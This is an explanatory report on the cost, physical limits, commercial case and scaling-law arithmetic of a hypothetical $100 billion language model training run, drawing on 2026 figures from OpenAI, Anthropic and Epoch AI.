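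GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2, and a factor of 500 is about two thirds of that increase on a logarithmic scale. Loss falls far more slowly than compute grows, so the model wouldn't be 500 times better at anything. The calculation leaves out any improvement in algorithms.

Infobae estimates that GPUs of this type rent for roughly $2.50 to $3.50 an hour. At those rates, running 1.17 million of them for 100 days would cost $7 to 10 billion. The training run for a "$100 billion LLM" in the sense of the 2024 rumour would therefore cost less than a tenth of $100 billion. A run that itself cost $100 billion would reach about 10²⁹ FLOP. Finishing it in 100 days would require 12 to 17 million GPUs, on sites worth about a trillion dollars or more.

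### How close developers have come

Training runs have become more expensive since 2020, though not as fast as some people expected. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) cites an estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3 and quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million. In 2023 Amodei suggested there might be a $10 billion model by 2025. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, extended the trend in hardware costs to $140 billion by 2030, but called this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

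OpenAI began releasing its current flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI said it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, in its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Infobae estimates that the run took 90 to 120 days and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Under the middle column's assumptions, a run of that size and length would use 8 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, about 40 to 50 times GPT-4's training compute and a tenth of what a $100 billion site could do. At Bernstein's price, the 100,000 GPUs and their share of the site represent about $8 billion of capital.

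Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said "400K GPUs coming online next", as quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Infobae also reported that he expected OpenAI to train its next model on 400,000 GPUs at once, but he did not say that one model would use them all. A model that did would run on about $33 billion of infrastructure.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was the world's largest AI data center in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In its September 2026 ranking, Epoch AI put the site's power capacity at about 946 megawatts. Even at $60 billion per gigawatt, a site that size would cost less than $60 billion, so no model has yet been trained at a single site with $100 billion of infrastructure.

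A developer could in principle exceed that figure by connecting several sites, but this makes training less efficient, and Anthropic, at least, has not spent enough to have done so. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its filing for a stock market listing. Leaked figures in the newsletter Big Technology (2026) put its infrastructure spending at $7.3 billion for 2025. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter of 2026, which implies total costs of about $15 billion, including salaries. Together, these sums come to about $31 billion since the start of 2025. Most of that can't have gone into the Claude 5.5 models released in September, since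 it also paid for earlier models and for serving customers.

Anthropic's commitments are far larger. According to the leaked figures, it expects to spend $518 billion on infrastructure over the next decade and can't cancel about 80% of that. Mowshowitz, who read the official filing, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Either sum would pay for several $100 billion sites. But Anthropic will spread the money over years and use much of it to run models for customers, so we can't infer the size of any model from either figure.

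Some of the confusion between these sums comes from the name "Stargate", which two projects have shared. The supercomputer rumoured in 2024 could have cost more than $115 billion, according to Reuters. The later joint venture, which OpenAI announced in January 2025, intended to invest $500 billion over four years. Marcus recounts that Elon Musk immediately questioned whether it had the money. Quartz (2026) reported that by May 2026 the joint venture had plans for about seven gigawatts and an estimated investment of more than $400 billion. One of its several planned sites, in Abilene, Texas, is already operating, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there before Astra, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone*.

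OpenAI and its partners are planning to spend more than the rumoured $100 billion, but that sum also buys less data-centre capacity than the rumour implied. According to press reports in 2024, the original campus would grow to as much as five gigawatts by 2030. If $100 billion was meant to cover all five, each gigawatt would have cost $20 billion, less than half of Epoch AI's later estimate.

The figures differ a good deal in how far one can trust them:

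| Figure | Amount | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPUs used to train Astra | More than 100,000 | Official (OpenAI) |
| Cost of Astra's training run | $0.5–1 billion | Press estimate (Infobae) |
| Capital cost of the GPUs Astra used | About $8 billion | Estimate, from Bernstein's price per rack |
| Power capacity of Colossus 2 | About 946 megawatts | Estimate (Epoch AI) |
| Investment in the Stargate joint venture | More than $400 billion | Press estimate (Quartz) |
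| Anthropic's compute spending, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | Official (filing) |
| Anthropic's compute commitments | $518 billion | Leaked |
| The same commitments | Roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz's reading of the official filing |

A site of the rumoured size may exist soon. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-size training runs a month by the end of 2027. Over 100 days, that is about 740 runs, or 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is rather more than the middle estimate for $100 billion. But this is a forecast of what the site could do if Microsoft used all of it to train one model.

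### Power, chips, data and latency

Physical limits, as well as money, could restrict the size of training runs. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four such limits would allow by 2030. It assumed that runs would last two to nine months and that no company could get more than part of the national supply of power and chips.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of a 10²⁸ FLOP run |
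| --- | --- | --- |
| Power, one campus of 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 1–30 |
| Power, a US network of 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2–200 |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 10–500 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 6–20,000 |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 300–10,000 |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 20 times the middle estimate of the compute $100 billion would buy, so on these figures no physical limit would prevent a developer from using such a site for one run.

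Power comes first because power stations take longer to build than data centers. The United States has built few very large plants recently, and the latest ones above three gigawatts took around five years. Data center builders have managed to find power so far. Training Llama 3.1 405B required 27 megawatts in 2024, and the Colossus 2 data center has about 35 times that. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in a single data center had doubled every seven months. At that rate, the record would more than triple in a year, but local opposition could slow growth. By November 2026, investors were worried that state governments would restrict construction.

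Manufacturers also have to make the chips. In 2024 the bottlenecks were advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory. Memory was still scarce in the autumn of 2026, when Intel blamed a shortage of it for a weak sales forecast.

Data could be a problem sooner than the table suggests. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token and works best with about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would train a model with about 9 trillion parameters on 180 trillion tokens. That is twelve times as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3, and Aschenbrenner estimates that Llama 3's training data was already close to everything usable online. Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 is between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens, but that includes images, audio and video and assumes the model sees the same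 data several times. A developer could probably find 180 trillion tokens, though many of them would teach the model less than ordinary good text does.

Latency limits the size of a training run because some of the work has to happen in order. The network processes a batch of text layer by layer, then works backwards through the same layers to compute the changes to its parameters, before starting the next batch. Adding chips lets it process more text in each batch, but beyond a certain size, larger batches hardly improve the training. After that, using more computation means processing more batches in sequence, and each batch takes some minimum time. On Epoch AI's figures, latency becomes a barrier only for runs at least 300 times the size of the $100 billion run.

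The most practical obstacle may be that companies need the chips for other things. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. He said that tying up so many for three months would be "pretty irresponsible" when OpenAI also had to serve customers and run experiments. Companies had also found that post-training for reasoning gave comparable improvements for far less money. He expected no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. Astra may have come close to 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, though some of its computation may have gone into post-training. The owner of a $100 billion site would also need chips for other work, so it would probably not use the whole site to train one model.

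### Whether customers would pay

Marcus's second guess was that most customers would not pay extra for a $100 billion model, because it would be only slightly better on many tasks than a $10 billion or $1 billion one and much more expensive to run. He made an exception for a model with a unique capability that customers would pay very high fees to use.

Customers have since paid a great deal for larger and better models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The paper suggests that the acceleration in 2026 may come from coding agents, which became good enough around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If so,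 coding may be the kind of exception Marcus had in mind.

Some of the annualised figures come from press reports, but Anthropic's filing gives official ones. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times that of a year earlier. In the second quarter, revenue rose by 1,368% and compute and infrastructure costs rose by 300%. Anthropic made its first operating profit that quarter, of close to $1 billion. (Its net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year is mostly an accounting charge caused by the company's rise in value.) Higher operating costs have therefore not stopped Anthropic from selling its models at a profit.

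This doesn't refute the guess, because nobody has sold a $100 billion model. Astra is at most a $1 billion model by the cost of its training run, and roughly a $10 billion model by the capital cost of its GPUs. Marcus was comparing models of that size with something 10 to 100 times more expensive. The revenue shows that customers paid for the earlier increases in scale, but he could still be right about the next one.

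Some evidence also suggests that customers are becoming unwilling to pay for the best model on every task. Christian Klein, chief executive of the software company SAP, told Big Technology that SAP doesn't always need the best model. Microsoft was considering offering a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek as a cheaper alternative in one of its products, according to Fortune (2026). The same article covers a newer version of Marcus's argument, that AI companies resemble airlines because they have high expenses, intense competition and small margins. Anthropic's 11% margin in the third quarter is small for a software company, although the company was making a loss a year earlier.

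If a $100 billion site lasts five years, it costs roughly $20 billion a year before electricity and staff. Anthropic could afford one such site at its present size, since its annualized third-quarter revenue is about $67 billion. Its commitments are harder to afford. The leaked $518 billion averages $52 billion a year over a decade, and $800 billion would average $80 billion, more than its present revenue. Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for them, and its growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, after revenue more than doubled in the second.

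Investors had similar worries in the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI had calculated in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, forcing them to draw on savings or borrow. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025, and Nvidia lost almost $450 billion in market value, as IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session* (2026) reports. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) described a wipeout for stocks tied to building AI data centers. Commentators blamed rising interest rates, the prospect of state restrictions, a poor forecast from the chipmaker Qualcomm, and fear that companies' debt would grow faster than their revenue.

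That last fear is close to Marcus's, but the fall in share prices is weak evidence for his guess. The fall had several causes, Nasdaq-100 futures were rising again the next day, and the chipmaker AMD had reported that week that its data-center sales had more than doubled. Share prices also reflect what investors expect the whole industry to earn on the money it has borrowed, and those earnings could disappoint them even if a $100 billion model were worth its price.

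## How prediction error falls as models grow

Developers can estimate how well a larger model will predict text before they train it. They use a formula that researchers have fitted to hundreds of smaller training runs:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

Here *L* is the loss on held-out text, *N* is the number of parameters in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. The other five symbols are constants that depend on the kind of text and the training method.

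*E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because a phrase like "The kettle" can continue in several ways. *A* / *N*^α is the extra loss from using a network too small to hold all the patterns in the text. *B* / *D*^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. These two terms add up to the reducible loss, which a developer can lower by spending more. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the two terms fall as *N* and *D* grow. If α is 0.35, for example, doubling the number of parameters lowers *A* / *N*^α by about 22%.

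### How researchers arrived at the formula

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published the first widely used version of the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), based on work at OpenAI. They found that loss fell as a power of the training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, and that some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Their formula set no minimum loss above zero. It also implied that developers should use most of any extra compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, they would train a model about five times larger on about twice as much text.

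Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and concluded that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with roughly the compute that DeepMind had used for an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as Gopher and more than four times as much training text, and it scored 67.5% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60%. The formula with *E*, *A* and *B* comes from this paper.

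The constants in it were wrong, though. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best balance of size and data in three ways, and the formula disagreed with the other two. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, recovered the data points from one of the paper's charts and fitted the formula again. They found that the published constants fitted the data poorly, and that the stated margins of error were so narrow that it would have taken over 600,000 training runs to justify them. Their own constants agree with the other two methods:

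| | Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) | Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Floor *E* | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| *A* | 406 | 482 |
| *B* | 411 | 2,085 |
| α (size) | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| β (data) | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Reducible loss left after 500 times the compute | 39% | 33% |

### From the formula to a $100 billion model

The last row of the table follows from the exponents. Training compute is about 6*ND*, so a developer with *k* times as much compute can make the model *n* times larger and the training data *d* times larger, as long as *nd* = *k*.

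To find the best split, suppose the developer adds 1% to the parameters and removes 1% of the tokens, which leaves the compute unchanged. The size term falls by about α percent and the data term rises by about β percent. The developer can't gain by shifting compute in either direction when these two changes cancel out, which happens when α times the size term equals β times the data term. This has to hold both before and after the increase in compute, so the two terms must shrink by the same factor:

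*n*^α = *d*^β

Combining this with *nd* = *k* gives *n* = *k*^(β/(α+β)), and the reducible loss shrinks by the factor

*k*^(αβ/(α+β))

With the corrected constants, the exponent αβ/(α+β) is 0.348 × 0.366 / 0.714, or about 0.18. Ten times the compute therefore leaves about 66% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute.

A $100 billion site could probably train a model with about 500 times GPT-4's compute. Since 500 to the power of 0.18 is about 3, this would leave about a third of the reducible loss. The table compares two hypothetical models, both trained by DeepMind's 2022 method with the best balance of size and data:

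| | With GPT-4's compute | With a $100 billion site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Parameters | 0.45 trillion | 11 trillion |
| Training tokens | 7.5 trillion | 155 trillion |
| Floor | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| **Total loss** | **1.901** | **1.845** |

The larger model's avoidable error is two thirds lower, but its total loss is only 3% lower. Perplexity falls from 6.7 to 6.3, so the average prediction is still about as uncertain as a choice among six tokens. People could cite either the two-thirds reduction or the 3% reduction, depending on how much they expect from the extra money.

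Neither percentage translates directly into ability. Small differences per token compound over a long text, so the larger model would assign a real 1,000-token text a probability about 2 × 10²⁴ times higher than the smaller model would. The larger model must have learned a good deal that the smaller one missed, but that could be knowledge of physics or the house style of a newspaper.

### Which errors remain

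Since the loss is an average, the formula doesn't show which mistakes a larger model would stop making. The $100 billion model in the table has a reducible loss of about 0.028 per token. Its probabilities could be slightly wrong everywhere, or they could be exactly right for 224 of every 225 tokens and badly wrong for the other, such as 0.001 for a word whose true probability is 0.5. The second pattern would produce about two gross errors per page and make the model much more dangerous to rely on.

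Researchers usually take the held-out text from the same sources as the training data, so unusual situations are about as rare in both. The formula therefore describes how fast a model improves on the kinds of text it has seen, in the proportions in which people write them. Marcus worries about cases outside that distribution, and a model could follow the curve exactly without getting better at them. One explanation of why loss follows a power law is that models learn common patterns first and rarer ones later, which would make rare cases the last to improve.

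### Extrapolating beyond the fitted range

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models with up to about 16 billion parameters. The $100 billion model in the table has nearly 700 times as many. Using the formula at that size assumes that the same pattern continues far beyond the models it was fitted to.

GPT-4 is one good precedent for this kind of extrapolation. In its 2023 technical report on the model, OpenAI reported accurately predicting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It measured this loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Extrapolating by a factor of 500 in compute is a smaller step. But OpenAI trained those smaller models by the same method as GPT-4, and it could choose which prediction to publish.

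The floor is a serious source of uncertainty. It is 1.69 under one set of constants and 1.82 under the other, and the difference of 0.13 is larger than the entire reducible loss of the model with GPT-4's compute (0.084). Small models are so far above the floor that an error of this size hardly affects how well the formula fits them, but it greatly changes the estimate of how much a very large model can still improve.

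The formula also assumes that the additional text is as good as the earlier text and the training works. A developer who runs short of good text and repeats some, or adds worse text, will get a higher loss than the formula predicts.

Training can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to scaling laws. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, a post on Dwarkesh Patel's site, describes an error that apparently slowed the original GPT-4 run. OpenAI was adding up many small numbers in a 16-bit format, in which the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. Once a running total is large enough, adding 1 doesn't change it, so a sum of ten thousand ones can get stuck far below ten thousand. Patel's unnamed source thinks new problems of this sort will keep appearing at each new scale. That's one person's opinion, but training at a $100 billion site would be at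 a scale nobody had tried.

### OpenAI's record of its own losses

Until November 2026, outsiders had little to compare with these predictions, because the leading developers had stopped publishing their losses. OpenAI then released losses for its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out data from its internal codebase, the dataset it relies on most to track pretraining. These losses are much lower than those in the tables above, mostly because code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so the two sets can't be compared.

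The post itself gives rounded values for a few models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article about a similar release from Anthropic, gives more precise values for several others:

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual next token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
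| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities, which follows directly from the loss.

The loss hardly changed for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. He dates the new improvement from GPT-5.3, in early 2026. The first gains only returned OpenAI to its 2025 level, with GPT-5.5 scoring about the same as GPT-4.5. The loss then fell below 0.8, a range OpenAI associates with new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and says they began to produce important results once it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

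Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from GPT-6.2's 0.761 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

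The first line averages over a period when loss fell by about 0.08, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a later period when it barely changed. The second line covers less than a year. So the sevenfold difference between them describes the chart fairly but is a poor basis for forecasting 2027.

The chart plots loss against time, so it doesn't test the scaling law either. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, takes it as evidence that pretraining has not stopped improving, but in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) he says he would still like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that, we can't tell whether loss stayed flat because more compute had stopped helping or because OpenAI hadn't used much more of it. Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 supports the second explanation.

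### What OpenAI thinks is wrong with the measure

OpenAI wants developers to use loss as a shared measure of how advanced their models are, and to agree on limits that nobody will cross until they can monitor their models better. It lists four weaknesses of the measure:

- Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their numbers are hard to compare.
- The loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
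- It misses improvements made outside pretraining, including chain of thought.
- Nobody knows how high the floor is.

The unknown floor makes it difficult to say what the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means. Suppose OpenAI had changed nothing but compute since GPT-4, and that the exponent of 0.18 also applied to its code. The compute needed for this fall would then depend almost entirely on the floor:

| Assumed floor | Compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 | Loss after a further tenfold increase |
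| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 7 times | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 13 times | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 41 times | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 1,100 times | 0.74 |

Both assumptions are certainly wrong to some extent. OpenAI has improved its methods since 2023, and the exponent for code may be different. Still, the table shows how little can be concluded from the published figures. The first Astra model probably took 40 to 50 times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-6.2 took about as much, then under the scaling law the extra compute alone could explain the fall in loss with a floor of 0.6, but not with a floor of 0.7.

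The last column shows roughly what a $100 billion site would add, since it could train with about ten times Astra's compute. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though it doesn't know what they will be. On these assumptions, the site would reach that range only if the loss floor is below about 0.58.

OpenAI also argues that loss will fall more slowly as it nears its floor, but that each small reduction will bring a larger gain in intelligence. This could be right, because the last patterns a predictor learns may be the hardest. But it also makes the theory harder to disprove, since a slow fall in loss could be taken as a sign of nearing the floor, while a fast one would count as progress.

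### Why loss fell faster in 2026

The most ordinary explanation is that OpenAI had delayed improvements and then made several at once. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI could then apply that research with far more compute than before. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 were enough for another large training run of three or four months. If this explanation is right, the later rate of improvement shouldn't last.

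OpenAI similarly attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and says automation contributed less. It could have reasons to play down how much AI is speeding up its research, but it could also have commercial reasons to exaggerate this, so its statement deserves some weight.

Others suspect that AI has contributed more. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, summarises a METR investigation at Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. If something similar was happening at OpenAI, it would explain part of the change in its losses.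 But a doubling is much less than a sevenfold increase, and the loss had already started to fall faster in February. OpenAI reports meaningful design contributions from AI only for its most recent models.

A third possibility is that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has this concern. He doubts it himself, but notes that OpenAI admits its set of held-out data is small. He adds that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If the new tokens are 10% longer on average, each one contains more text to predict, so a model that is just as good per character will have a 10% higher loss per token. In that case GPT-4o was a bigger improvement on GPT-4 than it appears from the figures, and the long plateau wasn't flat. This can't explain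 the fall in 2026, though, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

Changes in training data are a better candidate. A model trained on more code will predict code better, whether or not it improves at anything else. OpenAI acknowledges that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the data it trained them on.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided the problem by comparing models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss. They trained small models with every combination of one year's public data and one year's public training methods, from 2019 to 2025. Better data had the same effect as 12 times as much compute, and better methods the same effect as 3.7 times as much. They used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of what a commercial model takes, so the ratio between the two effects may be quite different for large models. But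 if data matters this much, a fall in loss over several years reflects both progress along one scaling curve and moves to a better curve.

Anthropic's figures provide a partial check. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws, responded to OpenAI by publishing the losses of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because each company uses its own data and units.

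Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster. According to 机器之心, it fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026, it fell from 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview to 0.225 for an unreleased model, or about 0.043 a year, which is about 2.4 times as fast. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI's acceleration is only an artefact of its test data. It also suggests that the sevenfold figure partly reflects OpenAI's long plateau, which Anthropic didn't share to the same extent.

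The same article reports METR's observation that the abilities of OpenAI's models, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), did not accelerate by nearly the same factor as the fall in their loss. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one scale. The backlog explanation fits the timing best, with some help from AI in developing the latest models. Changes in the training data may also have exaggerated the speedup in loss.

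### GPT-4.5, Behemoth and Mythos

A few models have served as informal tests of the effect of size. One is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model up to then. OpenAI didn't disclose the size, but Andrej Karpathy, one of the company's founders, estimated that pretraining used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4's. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and stopped offering them the model less than five months after its release.

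If Karpathy's figure is right and GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, its loss is higher than the scaling law predicts. That much compute should have left 66% of GPT-4's reducible loss, the part above the floor. The floor can't be above 0.732, because OpenAI has since trained a model with that loss. With the floor at 0.732, GPT-4.5 should have reached about 0.85, but it reached only 0.876. A lower floor would make the predicted loss lower still. Some of the gap could come from the new tokenizer, a smaller exponent for code, or a training mixture with less code, and Karpathy's figure could be too high. Still, the gap is a reason to be careful about applying an exponent from one kind of text to another company's model.

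GPT-4.5 improved on the smaller GPT-4o, scoring 137 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, ten points higher. It disappointed people because customers could already get a better model, o1, for less money. OpenAI had built o1 with reinforcement learning on a base with the same loss as GPT-4o, and it scored 142.5.

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is weaker evidence against the scaling law than its size suggests. Meta announced it in April 2025, while it was still in training, with almost 2 trillion parameters. The following month The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough, and Meta never released it. Behemoth was a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network, and it used 288 billion parameters per token. If Meta trained it on about 30 trillion tokens, the size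 of the Llama 4 data set, the run took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That's only 2.6 times GPT-4's compute, and under the scaling law, that increase would leave 84% of the reducible loss.

Meta may also have made a mistake in training the Llama 4 models. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* repeats a rumour about how Meta assigned tokens to experts. In one method, each expert picks the tokens it is best suited to, which keeps the experts equally busy. But its choice can depend on tokens that come later in the text, so the model is trained with information it won't have when it writes, because those tokens won't exist yet. The rumour is about Llama 4 in general, and nothing confirms that this mistake caused Behemoth's problems.

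Claude Mythos Preview had the opposite reception. Mowshowitz thinks progress was accelerating anyway, but grants that someone looking only at public models could see a step change at Mythos. Its loss was 0.250, well below the 0.279 of the Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet models. Anthropic hasn't said how large Mythos is, though people naturally credited its size for the improvement.

But McCandlish, now Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often much less, including models that advanced the frontier. That limit is five times the compute used to train GPT-4. Since he said "most", Mythos may be an exception. If it isn't, the extra compute alone would have cut the reducible loss of a model like GPT-4 by at most a quarter, and the rest of the improvement came from better data and methods.

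Comparing Anthropic's models with OpenAI's is more informative than looking at any single model. OpenAI probably used 8 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP to train the first Astra, at least eight times McCandlish's limit. Yet on Anthropic's index, the later GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, scores 179.4. The three-point lead means little, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's only as publicly available. But if Fable 5.2 is among the models below the limit, the two companies reached about the same level with very different amounts of training compute.

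According to 机器之心, Kaplan concludes from this that a company could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP for one training run, a hundredth of what a $100 billion site could do in 100 days. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic is committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, and in Kaplan's view most of that money would improve its models without making any one of them very large.

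## Rare cases and the comparison with driverless cars

Marcus said an "endless long tail of outliers" had crippled driverless cars, and he thought a $100 billion model might have the same problem. A long tail consists of very many kinds of cases that are each rare but together common. We can't infer much about how a model handles these cases from a falling average loss, so the question is how quickly a growing model learns things it seldom sees.

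Suppose we sort the cases a system meets into types and rank the types by frequency. In the simplest description of a long tail, the probability that the next case belongs to type number *k* is

*p*(*k*) = *k*^−(1+α) / ζ(1+α)

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(1+α) is the sum of *k*^−(1+α) over all *k*, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller α puts more of the cases in the tail. If α is 0.3, the most common type accounts for 25% of cases, and the 1,000th most common type accounts for about one case in 31,000. All the rarer types together make up 11% of cases.

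### Learning the common skills first

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used this distribution to explain why loss falls as a power of model size. They assume that a network's abilities consist of separate skills, which they call quanta, such as recalling a particular fact or continuing a numbered sequence. The network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns skills in order of how often they help to predict the text. Once it has learned the first *n* skills, it makes avoidable errors only on cases that need one of the others. Adding up the probabilities of those cases gives approximately

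share of cases not covered ≈ *n*^−α / (α ζ(1+α))

If every missing skill adds the same amount of loss to the cases that need it, the reducible loss is proportional to this share. If every skill also takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the size of the network, and the result is the size term of the scaling law. For α = 0.3:

| Skills learned | Share of cases not covered |
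| --- | --- |
| 10 | 42% |
| 100 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 5.3% |
| 100,000 | 2.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3% |

Halving the uncovered share takes 2^(1/α) times as many skills, which is about ten times as many here. (The value 0.3 is an illustration, slightly below the size exponents that researchers have fitted to DeepMind's models.)

Michaud and colleagues also built an artificial task that works this way. It has 500 subtasks, and in each one a network must decide whether three particular bits out of 100 add up to an odd or an even number. Some subtasks come up much more often than others, following a power law. As the networks grew, they learned each subtask quite suddenly, with the common ones roughly first. The average loss still fell smoothly, so networks can gain abilities suddenly even when the loss curve is smooth.

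We can use the same model to estimate how much a $100 billion site would improve on GPT-4. A network needs some minimum number of examples of each skill, so the training text has to grow faster than the number of skills. With α at 0.3, learning ten times as many skills takes ten times the parameters and 20 times the text, and therefore 200 times the compute. The site could provide about 500 times GPT-4's compute, enough for about 15 times as many skills. The uncovered share would fall to about 44% of GPT-4's. If GPT-4 failed on 5% of the cases in some job because they were too rare, the larger model would fail on about 2.2%.

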